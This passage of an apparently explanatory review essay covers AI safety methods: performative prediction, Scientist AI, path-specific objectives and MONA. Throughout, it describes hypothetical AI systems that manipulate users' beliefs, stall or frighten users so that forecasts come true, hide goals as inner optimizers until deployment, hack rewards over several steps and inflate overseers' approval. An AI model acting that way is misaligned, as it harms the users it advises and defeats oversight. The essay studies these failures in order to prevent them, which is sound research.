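Nobody can currently compute either factor. Researchers could disprove a claim that R_shell is small by finding many dangerous predictors with similar losses, but failing to find any would not prove the claim. Sampling random networks would reveal little about the bands that matter most, because a random network almost never predicts well. For now, the theorem is more useful for working out what a safety case would need than for judging how safe a particular system is.

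Bengio and colleagues also exclude several dangers from their argument, such as errors caused by too little data or computing power and people's misuse of accurate predictions. The argument measures risk by Pₙ, which may miss a hazard that is absent from the data. It requires that even a perfect copy of Pₙ be safe behind the guardrail, although many answers that each add a little risk could together exceed the limit. It also assumes that saying nothing is the cautious choice, which would be false for an advisor asked about chest pain.

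### Retraining on the effects of earlier answers

The rule against rewarding consequences applies within each training run. Bengio and colleagues allow developers to record what happened after deployment and add it to a larger dataset for the next run. The next predictor therefore learns from outcomes that the previous predictor's answers helped produce.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) analyses a simple version of this process called repeated risk minimization. In each round, the developer chooses the model with the lowest loss on data generated while the previous model was in use. A model is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that its own use produces. When the model forecasts a single probability, each round replaces the forecast p with f(p), the probability that resulted from publishing p, so a stable forecast is a fixed point of f.

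The newspaper's forecasts of a bank run illustrate a possible result of this. A forecast of 10, 60 or 90 percent would come true. The following figures come from applying the formula for f repeatedly, starting from two slightly different forecasts.

| Rounds of retraining | First forecast 55% | First forecast 65% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 72% |
| 10 | 22% | 83% |
| Eventually | 10% | 90% |

No model in either series can improve its score by causing or preventing a run, because each is fitted to how often runs occurred in data that is already fixed. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that this could be safer than a forecaster that chooses its prediction to get the best score. But as with Heitzig's start-up founder, the starting forecast determines which fixed point is reached, so the bank may fail because an early model put the chance of a run at 65 percent instead of 55.

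Retraining reliably settles on a single stable point if the world reacts weakly enough to the model. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* gives the condition as ε < γ/β, where ε measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, γ is the loss's minimum curvature, and β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change. For a single number scored by squared error, γ and β are equal, so a one-point change in the forecast must move the average outcome by less than one point. Armstrong and O'Rorke's fictional companies meet this condition because a one-point change moves their profits by 0.6 points, so each round of retraining removes 40 percent of the remaining distance to the stable point.

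The bank does not meet the condition. Near 60 percent, each extra point in the forecast raises the true chance of a run by about 1.2 points, so the two series move apart. In other cases retraining never settles. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the model alternates between 0 and 1 forever. The Covid-19 forecasts that trigger social distancing could swing in the same way.

Keeping the old data slows the drift but does not stop it. Suppose the dataset holds t batches of equal size and the forecaster reports the average outcome. A new batch moves the forecast 1/(t + 1) of the way towards the latest result. These steps shrink, but their sum has no upper limit, so the forecast still approaches a fixed point. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024) also prove, in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, that using data from earlier rounds lets retraining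 settle at a stable point in a broader class of problems.

A predictor could avoid this drift if each record included the forecast people had read. It could then learn how outcomes depend on the forecast, instead of treating the latest outcomes as independent of it. Scientist AI is meant to have this kind of understanding, but someone must still decide which forecast to publish.

### Choosing among self-fulfilling answers

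Scientist AI leaves that decision to its outside code, which looks for an answer q to a question y in context x that satisfies

q = Q(y | x, do(q)),

which makes q a fixed point by the predictor's own estimate. If several answers qualify, the code's written criteria may favour the one with the lower predicted risk of harm. If the designers count a bank run as a harm, the code would publish the forecast of 10 percent.

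The choice is harder for the user with the job offers. Suppose a forecast of either 0.3 or 0.8 that she will stay would be accurate if she saw it. Neither staying nor leaving is a harm, so the harm criterion doesn't settle which number to show, yet the code's choice would greatly affect what she does. A rule of choosing the lowest expected error would select 0.8, but this would bring back the preference for predictable users that the training rule had removed. The code could show her both numbers, but that would also affect her decision. The choice is still not neutral when it is made in code, though people can then see it and correct it.

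### Goals formed inside the network

Even if training never rewards influence, a network might form a goal of its own. It could predict accurately during training and pursue that goal once people relied on it. Safety researchers use the term "inner optimizer" for a network that learns to search for ways to reach a goal.

Bengio and colleagues reply that the bound also covers inner optimizers, since it counts dangerous predictors whatever causes their errors. The network would also have to underestimate harm across many questions, and the loss penalizes such errors because training must include questions about harm. The predictor keeps no memory between questions, which makes it harder to coordinate these errors. But this reply depends on R_shell and C_bad being small, which a critic who expects hidden goals to be common among capable networks would dispute. An inner optimizer might also make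 only a few errors, on questions unlike any in training.

A related objection is that a network's answers may not reveal everything it has learned. Scientist AI would therefore include an explainer, which proposes statements in plain language that might explain the evidence. The predictor assigns each statement a probability and uses these probabilities to produce its final answer. If the network relied on a hidden plan that it could put into words, the plan should appear in some of these explanations. Bengio and colleagues concede that knowledge the network cannot put into words could remain hidden.

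No one has yet shown that a predictor built to the full design works. Bengio and colleagues set requirements for turning raw text into attributed statements but do not give a finished method. They also do not want to start from an ordinary pretrained language model, because it may have absorbed human drives from its training text. OpenForecaster8B did start from such a model, so we do not know whether the stricter design can match its forecasting results. Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio about the proposal, reports that critics doubt it would be technically sound in practice and worry that it may arrive too late to matter.

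## Cutting influence paths out of the objective

Counterfactual oracles and Scientist AI keep all effects of published answers out of training. A path-specific objective counts some of those effects, but only if they influence the reward along causal paths the designer has approved. For example, a news recommender could be rewarded for showing people articles they like, but not for changing their tastes to make them easier to please.

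*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) proposed such a scheme for a recommender rewarded for clicks. The recommender would choose posts by predicting what the user would click on if her opinions had not changed. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) extended the idea to agents that act over many steps.

Holtman gives a small example in the discussion of *Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021), an essay on the weaknesses of the proposal. A website suggests five posts one after another, and the user leaves as soon as she doesn't click. She clicks on each cat post with probability 0.5. She would click on a first panda post with probability only 0.4, but reading it would make her so fond of pandas that she would click on all the rest. Five cat posts get 0.97 clicks on average and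 five panda posts get 2, so a site that maximizes clicks shows pandas. If the site calculates as though her feelings about pandas stay the same, each panda post has a 0.4 chance of a click and the series gets only 0.66 clicks on average, so the site shows cats.

### Delicate state and stability

Farquhar and colleagues divide the world into a delicate state, Z, and a robust state, S, which is everything else. A part of the world, such as a person's political beliefs, is delicate if it is hard to define a reward for and easy to manipulate. A designer might have no defensible ranking of beliefs to build into a reward, or might have one but be unable to write it down.

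Other cases are hard for different reasons. If the delicate thing is the program that computes the reward, an agent that alters it may escape any penalty for doing so. If it is a share price, a reward for moving it could be a reward for illegal market manipulation. Some roles also require people to disregard certain consequences, as when a judge applies the law without considering political effects.

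Farquhar and colleagues remove the agent's incentive to control Z. Leaving Z out of the reward function is not enough, because a recommender rewarded only for clicks can still get them by changing users' political beliefs.

This makes the agent safe only if Z is also stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare a stable state to a puzzle box, which opens easily when pressed the right way in the right places but survives fumbling and even use as a mallet. Political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already form them amid many competing attempts at persuasion, but this is a hypothesis. Farquhar and colleagues know of no way to prove stability in general, though a single harmful example can disprove it.

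### The objective

Let a be the action under consideration and ā a default action, such as saying nothing. Let π be the policy the agent expects to follow afterwards, and let Z_ā be the course that the delicate state would take after the default. The agent maximizes the average of

U(a, π, Z_ā),

which is its total reward if it takes a and then follows π while Z develops as it would have after ā. An ordinary agent maximizes the average of U(a, π, Z_a), in which Z responds to the action. The full definition also subtracts the reward for the default action, but that is the same for every a and doesn't affect the choice.

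Leaving out π for brevity, we can split the gain from choosing a over the default into two parts:

U(a, Z_a) − U(ā, Z_ā) = [U(a, Z_ā) − U(ā, Z_ā)] + [U(a, Z_a) − U(a, Z_ā)].

The first bracket is the path-specific effect, and the second is what the agent gains by changing Z. If cat posts are the default, showing panda posts instead gains the agent 2 − 0.97 = 1.03 clicks. This total combines a gain of 1.34 clicks from changing the user's tastes with a path-specific effect of −0.31.

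The agent has no control incentive on Z because Z_ā is the same whatever the agent does. In the causal influence diagram, the objective removes the arrows from the agent's actions to Z. It also removes the arrows from S to Z, since an advisor might otherwise change a user's wishes indirectly through S, for example by sending her to a rally. No directed path then leads from the action to Z, so the graphical test proved by Everitt and colleagues rules out an instrumental control incentive. The test applies because an agent that is optimal under the path-specific objective in the real world is also optimal under the ordinary reward in this altered diagram.

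Removing the arrows changes only the calculation. In reality, the agent's actions can still change Z, and the agent can still observe Z and adapt to it.

### Choosing the default

A designer has to estimate Z_ā, and Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to do it. The most principled is to choose a trusted default policy and simulate how Z would develop under it. This requires a good model of the whole system, including its users. A designer without such a model can write a rule for how Z tends to drift on its own. The simplest method is to freeze Z at its present value, which is reasonable if Z would change little over the period.

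Whichever method the designer chooses, the estimate must not depend on the agent's action or its effects; otherwise, the control incentive returns. If the designer inserts Z's actual response to the agent, the method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

Several older proposals are special cases of this approach that differ in their choice of default. Some apply the freezing method with the reward function as the delicate state. They judge future events with a frozen copy of the present reward function, so an agent gains nothing by tampering with it. Others ask people to rate an action different from the one the agent took, which draws the default from the agent's own policy. Farquhar and colleagues point out that all these proposals need the delicate state to be stable, which earlier work had not acknowledged.

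### A person on the path

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the objective with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The short way runs beside a river, and a person is blocking it. The person's position is the delicate state. The agent can take the long way, try the short way or push the person into the water.

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
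| Take the long way | Reward 1, episode ends | Reward 1, episode ends |
| Take the short way | Nothing happens | Reward 10, episode ends |
| Barge | Person falls in, reward 0 | Nothing happens |

An ordinary agent barges, takes the short way and earns 10. A path-specific agent that treats the person's position as fixed calculates that the short way will stay blocked even if it barges, so it takes the long way and earns 1. The lower reward is intentional, because the reward function leaves out the harm to the person. If barging carried a penalty of 11, the ordinary agent's plan would earn −1 and the path-specific agent's plan would still earn 1. A designer could add that penalty in this example, but the method is meant for cases in which nobody knows how to write one.

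Farquhar and colleagues then gave the agent a 10 percent chance of taking a random action at each step, so it sometimes knocks the person into the river by accident. At the next step, it freezes the person's position in the river and takes the short way, which is already open. Its average reward is 1.43, or 0.9 if barging carries the penalty.

This flexibility makes sense when the agent is fetching ice cream, but it has a drawback for an advisor that talks to the same person many times. Each decision starts from the current delicate state, including any changes the advisor has already caused. If an early message happens to put a user off her other job offers, later advice will take her new attitude as given. The advisor has no incentive to cause such changes, but it can benefit from them once they have happened.

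### A simulated news service

The main experiment reuses a simulated news service that Krueger and colleagues built to study auto-induced distributional shift, a change that an algorithm causes in its own future inputs. They call the incentive to cause such a shift "hidden" if the learner would not learn to act on it even with unlimited training. Changing the training method can reveal the incentive. Population-based training did this in the news service, which made users' interests drift faster.

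The service has ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, and the top article is the one the recommender predicts she will click on. Her interest in that type of article then increases, and users of her type become more or less likely to return depending on how much the article interests them. Krueger and colleagues based these rules on evidence that repeated exposure makes a claim seem more credible and that people seek out material that suits their views. In their 20 runs, one type of user typically came to dominate the audience within a few hundred steps.

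Krueger and colleagues' remedy, context swapping, rotates learners among copies of the environment. In a simple test, Q-learning wrongly learned to sacrifice present reward for future reward in 10 of 30 runs without swapping and in none with it. Swapping failed in the news service, and they thought it unsuitable there because the copies come to have different users and so need different recommendations.

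Farquhar and colleagues ran the simulation with 100 random seeds, using 20 recommenders and 2,000 steps in each run. Every ten steps, copies of the best recommenders replaced the worst. The researchers treated users' interests as delicate, but not users' loyalty, because they considered it fair for a service to win loyalty by being good. The system used the path-specific objective only to choose which recommenders to copy, scoring each by the clicks it would have received if users' interests had followed a default course.

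All three kinds of default reduced the drift in interests. One froze interests at their starting values, another let each user's favourite topic grow slightly more popular at every step, and the third simulated interests under random recommendations. The third did slightly better than the others. The defaults left accuracy about the same, did not affect changes in loyalty, and lengthened training by less than 15 percent. Context swapping slowed the drift at first because it slowed learning, but the recommenders eventually became more accurate and caused more drift.

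Farquhar and colleagues' framework shows why swapping fell short. Swapping uses the other copies' users as a stand-in for the users a recommender would have had under a default, but the copies stop resembling one another over time. Each recommender also returns to its old copy after a while and can then benefit from its earlier influence on the users there.

A path-specific objective removes only the additional drift in users' interests that comes from the recommender's incentive to change them. In the simulation, even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some drift, because the simulated users grow fonder of whatever they see. An accurate recommender speeds up this drift even without an incentive to do so, because it shows a user the same topic more often.

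The result is encouraging but narrow. The recommenders still learned from ordinary clicks, so the experiment tested the objective only as a way to select among short-sighted learners and did not test an agent that plans far ahead. The simulated users also had explicit interests that the program could read and reset, which nobody can do with a real person's beliefs.

### What experiments cannot measure

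With real users, a designer has to work out how a person would have behaved if one part of her mind had developed differently. The designer can in principle find this out by experiment when the effect takes a single step, but generally not when it takes more.

Suppose an advisor suggests that a student attend a university open day. The visit would give her useful contacts and also change what she wants to study. Calculating the path-specific objective requires knowing how things would turn out if she had the contacts she would make by attending but still wanted to study what she would have chosen had she stayed at home. No student can both attend and stay at home, and comparing students who attended with students who didn't can't give the answer without further assumptions. Farquhar and colleagues cite a 2005 theorem that identifies exactly when this problem arises. It arises here because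 the visit affects her future both through her contacts, a path the objective keeps, and through what she wants to study, a path it removes.

In a simulator, a programmer can avoid the difficulty by running the same episode twice with the same random events and combining the results. For real users, the designer needs a model. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) points to earlier work that infers a user's hidden preferences from gradual shifts in her behaviour over many interactions, under certain assumptions about how those preferences change. Carey and colleagues had suggested learning from users who each see only one post, because the system has not yet influenced their opinions. Holtman objects that this would discard most of the data and might make the recommendations much worse.

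An inaccurate estimate of Z_ā may make the advice worse, but it does not by itself restore the control incentive, because any estimate that does not depend on the agent's action still cuts the path. A more serious problem arises when the agent has to learn how reward depends on Z and on everything else at once.

### Influence without an incentive

Armstrong and Gorman illustrate the problem using a mobile game whose objective is to sell players expensive equipment. The game can match a beginner against a stronger opponent who carries a costly weapon. The beginner loses, concludes that the weapon made the difference and buys one. To remove the incentive for this trick, a designer treats the player's ranking of the weapons as delicate and freezes it at its original value.

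The method works in one version of the example, where the choice is between a plain longsword and a flashy, more expensive sword that is equally effective. The player learns that swords are useful whichever one beats her. If her ranking had not changed, she would buy the cheaper sword in both cases, so the game gains nothing by showing her the flashy one.

In another version the expensive weapon is a mace. A player who loses to a mace starts to overrate maces, but she also starts to learn how to use one. In the game's records these two changes always occur together, and a purchase follows. A model trained on the records could attribute the purchase to either change. If it attributes the purchase to the skill, freezing the ranking makes no difference, and the game keeps matching beginners with mace-wielding opponents. The records can't reveal this error, because they contain no player who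 has the skill without the overrating.

More varied records would include a few such players, but they might be very unusual. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who never noticed how powerful the mace was and bought it for its looks. The game would then base its treatment of all players on what this artist did.

In the discussion, researchers who had worked on the original proposal agreed that a variable without a control incentive can still be influenced, especially when it is statistically linked to the reward. They had already changed the term "control incentive" to "instrumental control incentive" to distinguish using a variable from merely affecting it. Armstrong replied that the danger goes beyond side effects, because the agent can learn to behave exactly as if it were manipulating the player. The mace example supports this reply. The proof applies to an agent that maximizes the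 true path-specific objective, but a real agent maximizes a learned estimate of it. That estimate can reintroduce the forbidden influence through a related variable.

Holtman suggests treating the player's skill as delicate too. That would fix the problem in this example, but each addition to the delicate state leaves the agent fewer ways to pursue its legitimate goal, and at the extreme it would do no better than choosing opponents at random.

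Side effects can be harmful even when the estimates are perfect. Farquhar and colleagues imagine a user whose present views make her most interested in material that would radicalize her. A recommender that ignores changes in her views would show it to her anyway.

Carey compares path-specific objectives with impact measures, which subtract a penalty from the reward when a variable moves away from a baseline. A penalty would discourage the recommender from showing the radicalizing material, but it would also give the recommender an incentive to hold the user's views near the baseline, even if she was about to change her mind for good reasons. Krueger and colleagues prefer an agent with no incentive to influence people's preferences to one that tries to preserve them, since preferences also change in response to good arguments and evidence. Carey concludes that impact measures suit cases in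 which designers know how the variable should behave, and path-specific objectives suit cases in which deliberate manipulation is the main worry.

Carey also shows that the incentives we attribute to an agent can depend on how we draw the diagram. A Q-learner estimates the long-term reward for each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. If the diagram shows an agent that maximizes reward, the future state of the world lies on the path to that reward, so the agent has an incentive to control it. If the diagram shows only a mechanism that picks the largest estimate, the same machine's effect on the future state counts as a side effect, although any harm it does is unchanged.

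### Which paths to cut for an advisor

Advice is useful because it changes what people believe and do. So a designer who treats everything about the user as delicate removes the incentive to steer, but also removes the reason for giving advice.

Suppose a student has to choose between a demanding statistics course and an easier one, and the advisor's reward is the rating out of ten that she gives the course she takes at the end of term. If the advisor compares the courses plainly, she takes statistics and gives it a 7. The advisor could instead persuade her that research is not for people like her, or stall until the statistics course is full.

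| What the advisor does | Course she takes | Her rating | Her rating if her wishes had not changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares the courses plainly | Statistics | 7 | 7 |
| Puts her off research | Easier course | 9 | 5 |
| Stalls until statistics is full | Easier course | 8 | 8 |

An ordinary advisor discourages her from research, which scores 9. If the designer treats her wishes as delicate, discouraging her scores only 5, but stalling scores 8, still more than honest advice. After the advisor stalls, she rates the easier course favourably because she had no alternative to regret. Treating her wishes as delicate therefore doesn't stop the advisor from steering her circumstances.

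The designer could add the number of free places to the delicate state, but would then have to anticipate every other circumstance the advisor might exploit. If the designer instead treats the student's choice of course as delicate, every message earns the advisor the same reward, so it learns nothing from training.

Her beliefs raise a similar difficulty. If they are treated as delicate, the advisor gets no reward for telling her truthfully that statistics leads to more jobs. If they are not, it can be rewarded as much for a useful falsehood as for a useful truth. A designer would struggle to count information and exclude persuasion, because a single sentence can do both, just as a single match taught the beginner about maces and made her overrate them.

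A recommender can steer a user without changing what she wants. Ward and colleagues describe one that earns reward when a user watches a video. She prefers either comedy or drama, and the recommender has access to that preference. It can show her what she prefers or something addictive that she would watch regardless. Both choices earn the full reward and neither changes her preference, so an objective that holds her preference fixed still scores them equally. Showing her what she prefers scores higher if the reward is calculated as though she were immune to the addictive video, but someone has to recognize that weakness and exclude it from the calculation.

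Cutting the path through the user works better for forecasters than for advisors that recommend a choice, because a forecast can affect its score through the user's behaviour but also enters the score directly. If the designer treats everything the user does as delicate and takes silence as the default, the score compares the forecast with what would have happened if the user had heard nothing. This is the counterfactual oracle's objective. The oracle's erasures make the default happen in a few episodes, so the designer doesn't have to simulate it. The rest of the path-specific approach is most valuable for recommendations, where silence doesn't produce the kind of result the score needs, but the designer then has to decide which changes in the user should count.

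### Whose preferences should count

Even a perfect model of the user would not settle that question. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) mathematically models a person whose way of judging events changes over time, and an AI that can influence the change. In the model, θ is the person's state of mind and R_θ is the corresponding reward function. When different states of mind favour different AI policies, no policy is best by all of them, so somebody has to choose which states count.

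Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and group the proposal by Farquhar and colleagues with those that judge each step by the preferences the person would have had without the AI. They write this objective as the average of

Σ_t Σ_θ P(θ_t = θ | π_noop) R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}),

where s is the state of the world, a is the AI's action and π_noop is a policy of always doing nothing. Each possible state of mind counts in proportion to its probability at time t if the AI had done nothing.

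In one example, an AI can expose a man named Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob would at first rate the exposure at −100. Once he believes the theories, he rates further exposure at +100, although he would lose interest if the AI stopped. An AI that adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them will convert him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead. A path-specific agent scores every exposure at −100, using the preferences Bob would have had without the AI, so it doesn't expose him to the theories.

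The choice of default matters if Bob is already a believer when the AI meets him. An agent that freezes his present preferences will keep exposing him indefinitely, which Carroll and colleagues call reward lock-in. An agent that predicts at the outset how his views would fade would soon stop. But if it restarts the prediction from his actual state at every step, as Farquhar and colleagues' estimates do, it finds a believer each time and keeps exposing him. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar risk for a therapy chatbot trained on a client's present preferences. If the client endorses unhealthy thought patterns at the start, the chatbot may encourage them even if he would later have questioned them.

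Another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, shows a problem that remains even when natural preferences are predicted correctly. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though it would not make him happy. Left alone, he never tries and keeps the ambition. His AI assistant could motivate him to write, but he would then come to hate the life of a poet. An assistant that judges by his natural preferences, the ones he would have had without it, pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he now rates each further step at −10. It has changed his preferences as a side effect of satisfying them. Whether it has served him well depends on whether we judge by his natural preferences or his new ones, and the objective uses the natural ones without justification.

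Judging by natural preferences also gives an AI no credit for helping people develop better ones. Carroll and colleagues point out that such influence may be the main benefit of tutors and therapy chatbots. They therefore propose allowing influence only when the person would judge the result at least as good as having no AI, from every state of mind they could reach. This protects Bob, but in his case it permits the AI only to do nothing. All eight objectives either allow some undesirable influence or are too cautious to be of much use.

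These deliberately simple examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would fail with real people. Carroll and colleagues also make the problem easier than it is by assuming that the AI knows how people's preferences change and that doing nothing is a well-defined option. They remain cautiously optimistic, since people manage to help one another acceptably without settling which of a person's successive selves should decide.

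Carroll and colleagues also examine having an AI plan over a shorter period. The AI then cannot learn influence that takes many steps, and it has less reason to use influence that is rewarded late. Converting Bob, for instance, isn't worthwhile within two steps. But some influence is rewarded immediately, and the AI doesn't account for harm that comes after its planning period. Clickbait raises engagement at first but erodes users' trust over time, which was one reason YouTube explored longer planning periods for its recommendations.

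## Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, or MONA, shortens an AI's planning period to a single step and relies on an overseer for foresight. The overseer judges how useful the step will be in the future, without seeing what follows, and this judgement becomes part of the reward. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues developed the method at Google DeepMind and described it in *MONA* (2025). Sebastian Farquhar had also led the work on path-specific objectives.

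MONA targets multi-step reward hacking. Reward hacking is earning a high reward in a way the designer would not want if they understood it, and the multi-step kind needs at least two steps, none of which would be enough alone. For example, an advisor might make a user wary of new employers in January, then in December forecast with great confidence that she will still be in her job at New Year. The January message earns nothing by itself, and the December forecast would be overconfident if she had stayed open to other offers. MONA does not prevent single-step reward hacks, such as a flattering reply that immediately wins a high rating.

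Developers usually deal with reward hacking by noticing it and changing the reward. That fails when an agent finds strategies nobody understands. Farquhar and colleagues compare the strategies people understand to the area lit by a spotlight. Many safety researchers try to widen that area by giving overseers better tools. MONA is instead meant to remove the agent's incentive to use strategies outside it.

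### Approval-directed agents

The idea goes back to Paul Christiano, who proposed approval-directed agents in 2014. In his example, a machine called Arthur estimates how highly its overseer, Hugh, would rate each possible action after thinking about it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. In chess, Arthur would play the moves Hugh considers good, even if a stranger move were more likely to win.

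Arthur therefore acts only on ideas that look good to both of them, which limits him to the lesser of their abilities. Christiano accepted this limit because he expected mistakes to do less damage. If Hugh rates actions carelessly, Arthur behaves carelessly and Hugh will probably notice, whereas a machine with a slightly wrong goal might pursue it relentlessly and have a reason to hide the error. Christiano hoped to start with weak machines and ordinary overseers, then strengthen both together.

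The ratings have to reflect the stakes. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1 percent chance of collapsing and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives the best action a 1 and every other action a 0, Arthur drives across, because crossing is 99 percent likely to be the best action. To prevent this, Hugh must rate a fatal crossing far below an unnecessary detour.

### The objective

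MONA turns this idea into a way of training agents that act over many steps. Let s_i be the state of the world at step i, a_i the agent's action and r the reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the agent to choose the action that maximizes

r(s_i, a_i) + 𝔼[Σ_{j=i+1}^{T} γ^{j−i} r(s_j, a_j)],

where T is the last step and γ is a discount, at most 1, that gives distant rewards less weight. Because of the sum, training can strengthen an action for the sake of a reward that arrives much later. MONA removes the sum and trains the agent to maximize

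r_I(s_i, a_i) + r_A(s_i, a_i).

Here r_I is the immediate reward, which is often zero until the agent finishes its task, and r_A is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. In practice, a single rating can cover both.

Suppose that in January the job advisor can either compare the offers fairly or dwell on the risks of new employers. It earns 1 minus the squared error of its December forecast. The user stays with probability 0.6 after the fair comparison and 0.95 after the warnings. The overseer slightly prefers the fair comparison.

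| January message | Approval in January | Average reward in December | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair comparison | 0.80 | 0.76 | 1.56 |
| Warnings about new employers | 0.70 | 0.95 | 1.65 |

Training on the total favours the warnings, even though the overseer rated the January message. MONA compares only 0.80 with 0.70, so it favours the fair comparison. The overseer needs only a slight preference for the better message, and doesn't have to detect the plan or know about the December forecast.

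If the overseer rated the two messages equally, MONA would not train the advisor to favor either one, so the advisor's initial habits would determine which it sent. Filan (2025) raised this problem in an interview with David Lindner, one of MONA's developers. Lindner replied that the first moves of a reward hack usually look odd for the task, so even a rough judge will tend to rate them lower. That is plausible when a robot covers a camera, but less convincing for advice, since a message that dwells on risks can seem prudent.

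### The incentives that remain

According to Theorem 3.1 in *MONA*, a MONA agent choosing a_i has an instrumental control incentive on the present state s_i, the immediate reward and the present approval, but not on the later states s_{i+1}, …, s_T or the later rewards. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent has such an incentive on every state and reward from step i onwards.

The proof applies the graphical test that Everitt and colleagues established for causal influence diagrams. With ordinary training, there is a path

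a_i → s_i → s_{i+1} → … → s_j → r_j

from the action to every later reward, and all those rewards count. With MONA, only the two rewards of step i count, and the only paths to them are a_i → s_i → r_I and a_i → s_i → r_A. The action still affects what happens later, but the later states don't lead to anything the agent is maximizing. In this diagram, s_i includes whatever the action changes at once.

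When the advisor writes in January, it has no incentive to shape the user's attitude in December, because that attitude is a later state. But the overseer's opinion of the January message is part of the present state, so the advisor still gains by making the message seem wiser than it is.

The theorem describes the agent's incentives but does not guarantee its behaviour. An agent might take the first step of a harmful plan because that step happens to win approval, then exploit the result. Farquhar and colleagues think an agent is much less likely to stumble on such a plan than to find it through training on later rewards, but they could not prove this.

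### Six ways to construct approval

The theorem holds only if the approval does not depend on the action's actual consequences. Within that limit, developers could determine approval with a handwritten rule, a model trained on people's ratings or an AI judge that applies written principles. An overseer could spend weeks investigating an action that took the agent a second. The agent could also explain why its action is a good idea, though this gives it another chance to mislead the overseer within the step.

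Farquhar and colleagues describe six constructions, in roughly decreasing order of safety. Suppose the overseer is a careers counsellor judging the advisor's January message.

The safest approach is for the counsellor to predict how he would finish the job himself if he took over after the message, and to approve of the message if it would help him finish it. This rewards the advisor only for starting plans that the counsellor could carry out, and not for first steps that only a better advisor could follow up.

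In a less restrictive method, the counsellor predicts how useful the message will be if the advisor itself continues, without seeing what it goes on to do. The counsellor must still understand why the message would help, but doesn't need the skill to complete the plan. Farquhar and colleagues used this method in their main experiments and expect it to be the right choice in many cases. Lindner told Filan that he often recognizes a student's research proposal as excellent even though he would never have thought of it.

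The counsellor could also delegate the prediction to a research team or a prediction market, which may see value he would miss in some plans. But people who bet on the advisor's future reward have no reason to care how it earns that reward. They might realize that the warnings will make the user predictable, and bid up the price. The counsellor would then see the high price and approve without learning the reason for it.

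Filan and Lindner worked out that such foresight is dangerous when an overseer can predict a plan's high reward but not the manipulation that produces it. An overseer who doesn't foresee the reward won't approve the plan for that reason, and one who foresees both will reject it. Lindner thinks a person imagining the future will rarely foresee the reward without the manipulation, but agrees that a prediction market could.

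The fourth construction replaces prediction with a trial. The counsellor takes over after the January message, either in an accurate simulator or in the real world, and the reward he earns becomes the approval. He would be unlikely to complete an elaborate fraud. But if he took over after the warnings, he would find a user who seems settled in her job, honestly forecast a 95 percent chance that she stays, and score well. He would have completed the reward hack without knowing it, and the warnings would receive high approval.

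In the fifth construction, the advisor completes the task in a simulator and the overseer judges the simulated consequences. With a perfect simulator, this creates much the same incentives as ordinary reinforcement learning. An imperfect simulator offers some protection, because the advisor cannot earn approval by exploiting anything it leaves out. If simulated users never lost interest in job offers, the advisor would gain nothing by trying to discourage those users. Liang and colleagues also based ratings on simulated consequences when they used simulated hindsight to improve shopping advice.

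At the far end, the overseer lets the whole course of events play out in reality and calculates the approval from the rewards that followed. The approval is then

r_A(s_i, a_i) = 𝔼[Σ_{j=i+1}^{T} γ^{j−i} r(s_j, a_j)],

and adding the immediate reward gives exactly the ordinary objective. MONA has no benefit in this case, although its training rule still looks only one step ahead.

Relying more on real outcomes generally raises the agent's reward and lowers safety. The higher reward may come from better strategies or from reward hacks, and the overseer may be unable to tell which.

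### How capable a MONA agent can be

Two theorems show that short-sighted training need not make an agent weak. If the approval equals the reward an expert would go on to earn after the agent's action, a perfectly trained MONA agent does at least as well as the expert from every state, while a perfect imitator would only match the expert. This is because the MONA agent picks the action at each step that would be best if the expert took over next. If the approval instead comes from the best possible policy, MONA finds a policy that is just as good.

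Both theorems measure performance by the reward the designer wrote down. If the best way to earn that reward is to hack it, approval that is ideal by this measure leads the MONA agent to the same hack. The theorems show that approval can provide enough foresight for good performance, but to keep the agent safe, the overseer also has to reject some of the highest-scoring plans.

This is a drawback when an excellent plan makes no sense to the overseer. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players at first thought was a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would have had great difficulty learning it. Filan, who follows computer Go, is less sure, because Lee and the commentators took the move seriously once they saw it. He suggests training a Go program on the approval of a strong amateur to see how far it could surpass the amateur. Lindner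 expects MONA agents to become considerably better than people at some tasks, but not to match everything that training on outcomes could achieve with a well-specified reward.

### Looking a few steps ahead

Developers can choose a compromise between MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning, called M-step myopia. The agent maximizes

𝔼[Σ_{j=i}^{i+M} γ^{j−i} r_I(s_j, a_j) + r_A(s_{i+M+1}, a_{i+M+1})].

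It counts the immediate rewards of the present step and the next M steps, and an overseer's approval stands in for everything after that.

Even a heavy discount gives later rewards some weight, whereas a cut-off removes their direct weight entirely. If each step of the job example lasts a month and the discount is 0.9, a December reward still counts at 31 percent of its full value in a January decision. The warnings would then score higher than the fair comparison whenever the overseer preferred the comparison by less than about 0.06. If M is 2, the December reward has no direct weight in the January decision.

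A reward in May can still affect the January message indirectly. With M set to 2, the January message is trained on rewards up to March, but the advisor's behaviour in March is trained on rewards up to May. The May reward can therefore change how the advisor behaves in March, and so which January message works best. Farquhar and colleagues say the results of this coupling are hard to predict, though they expect it to be less harmful than optimizing for the distant reward directly.

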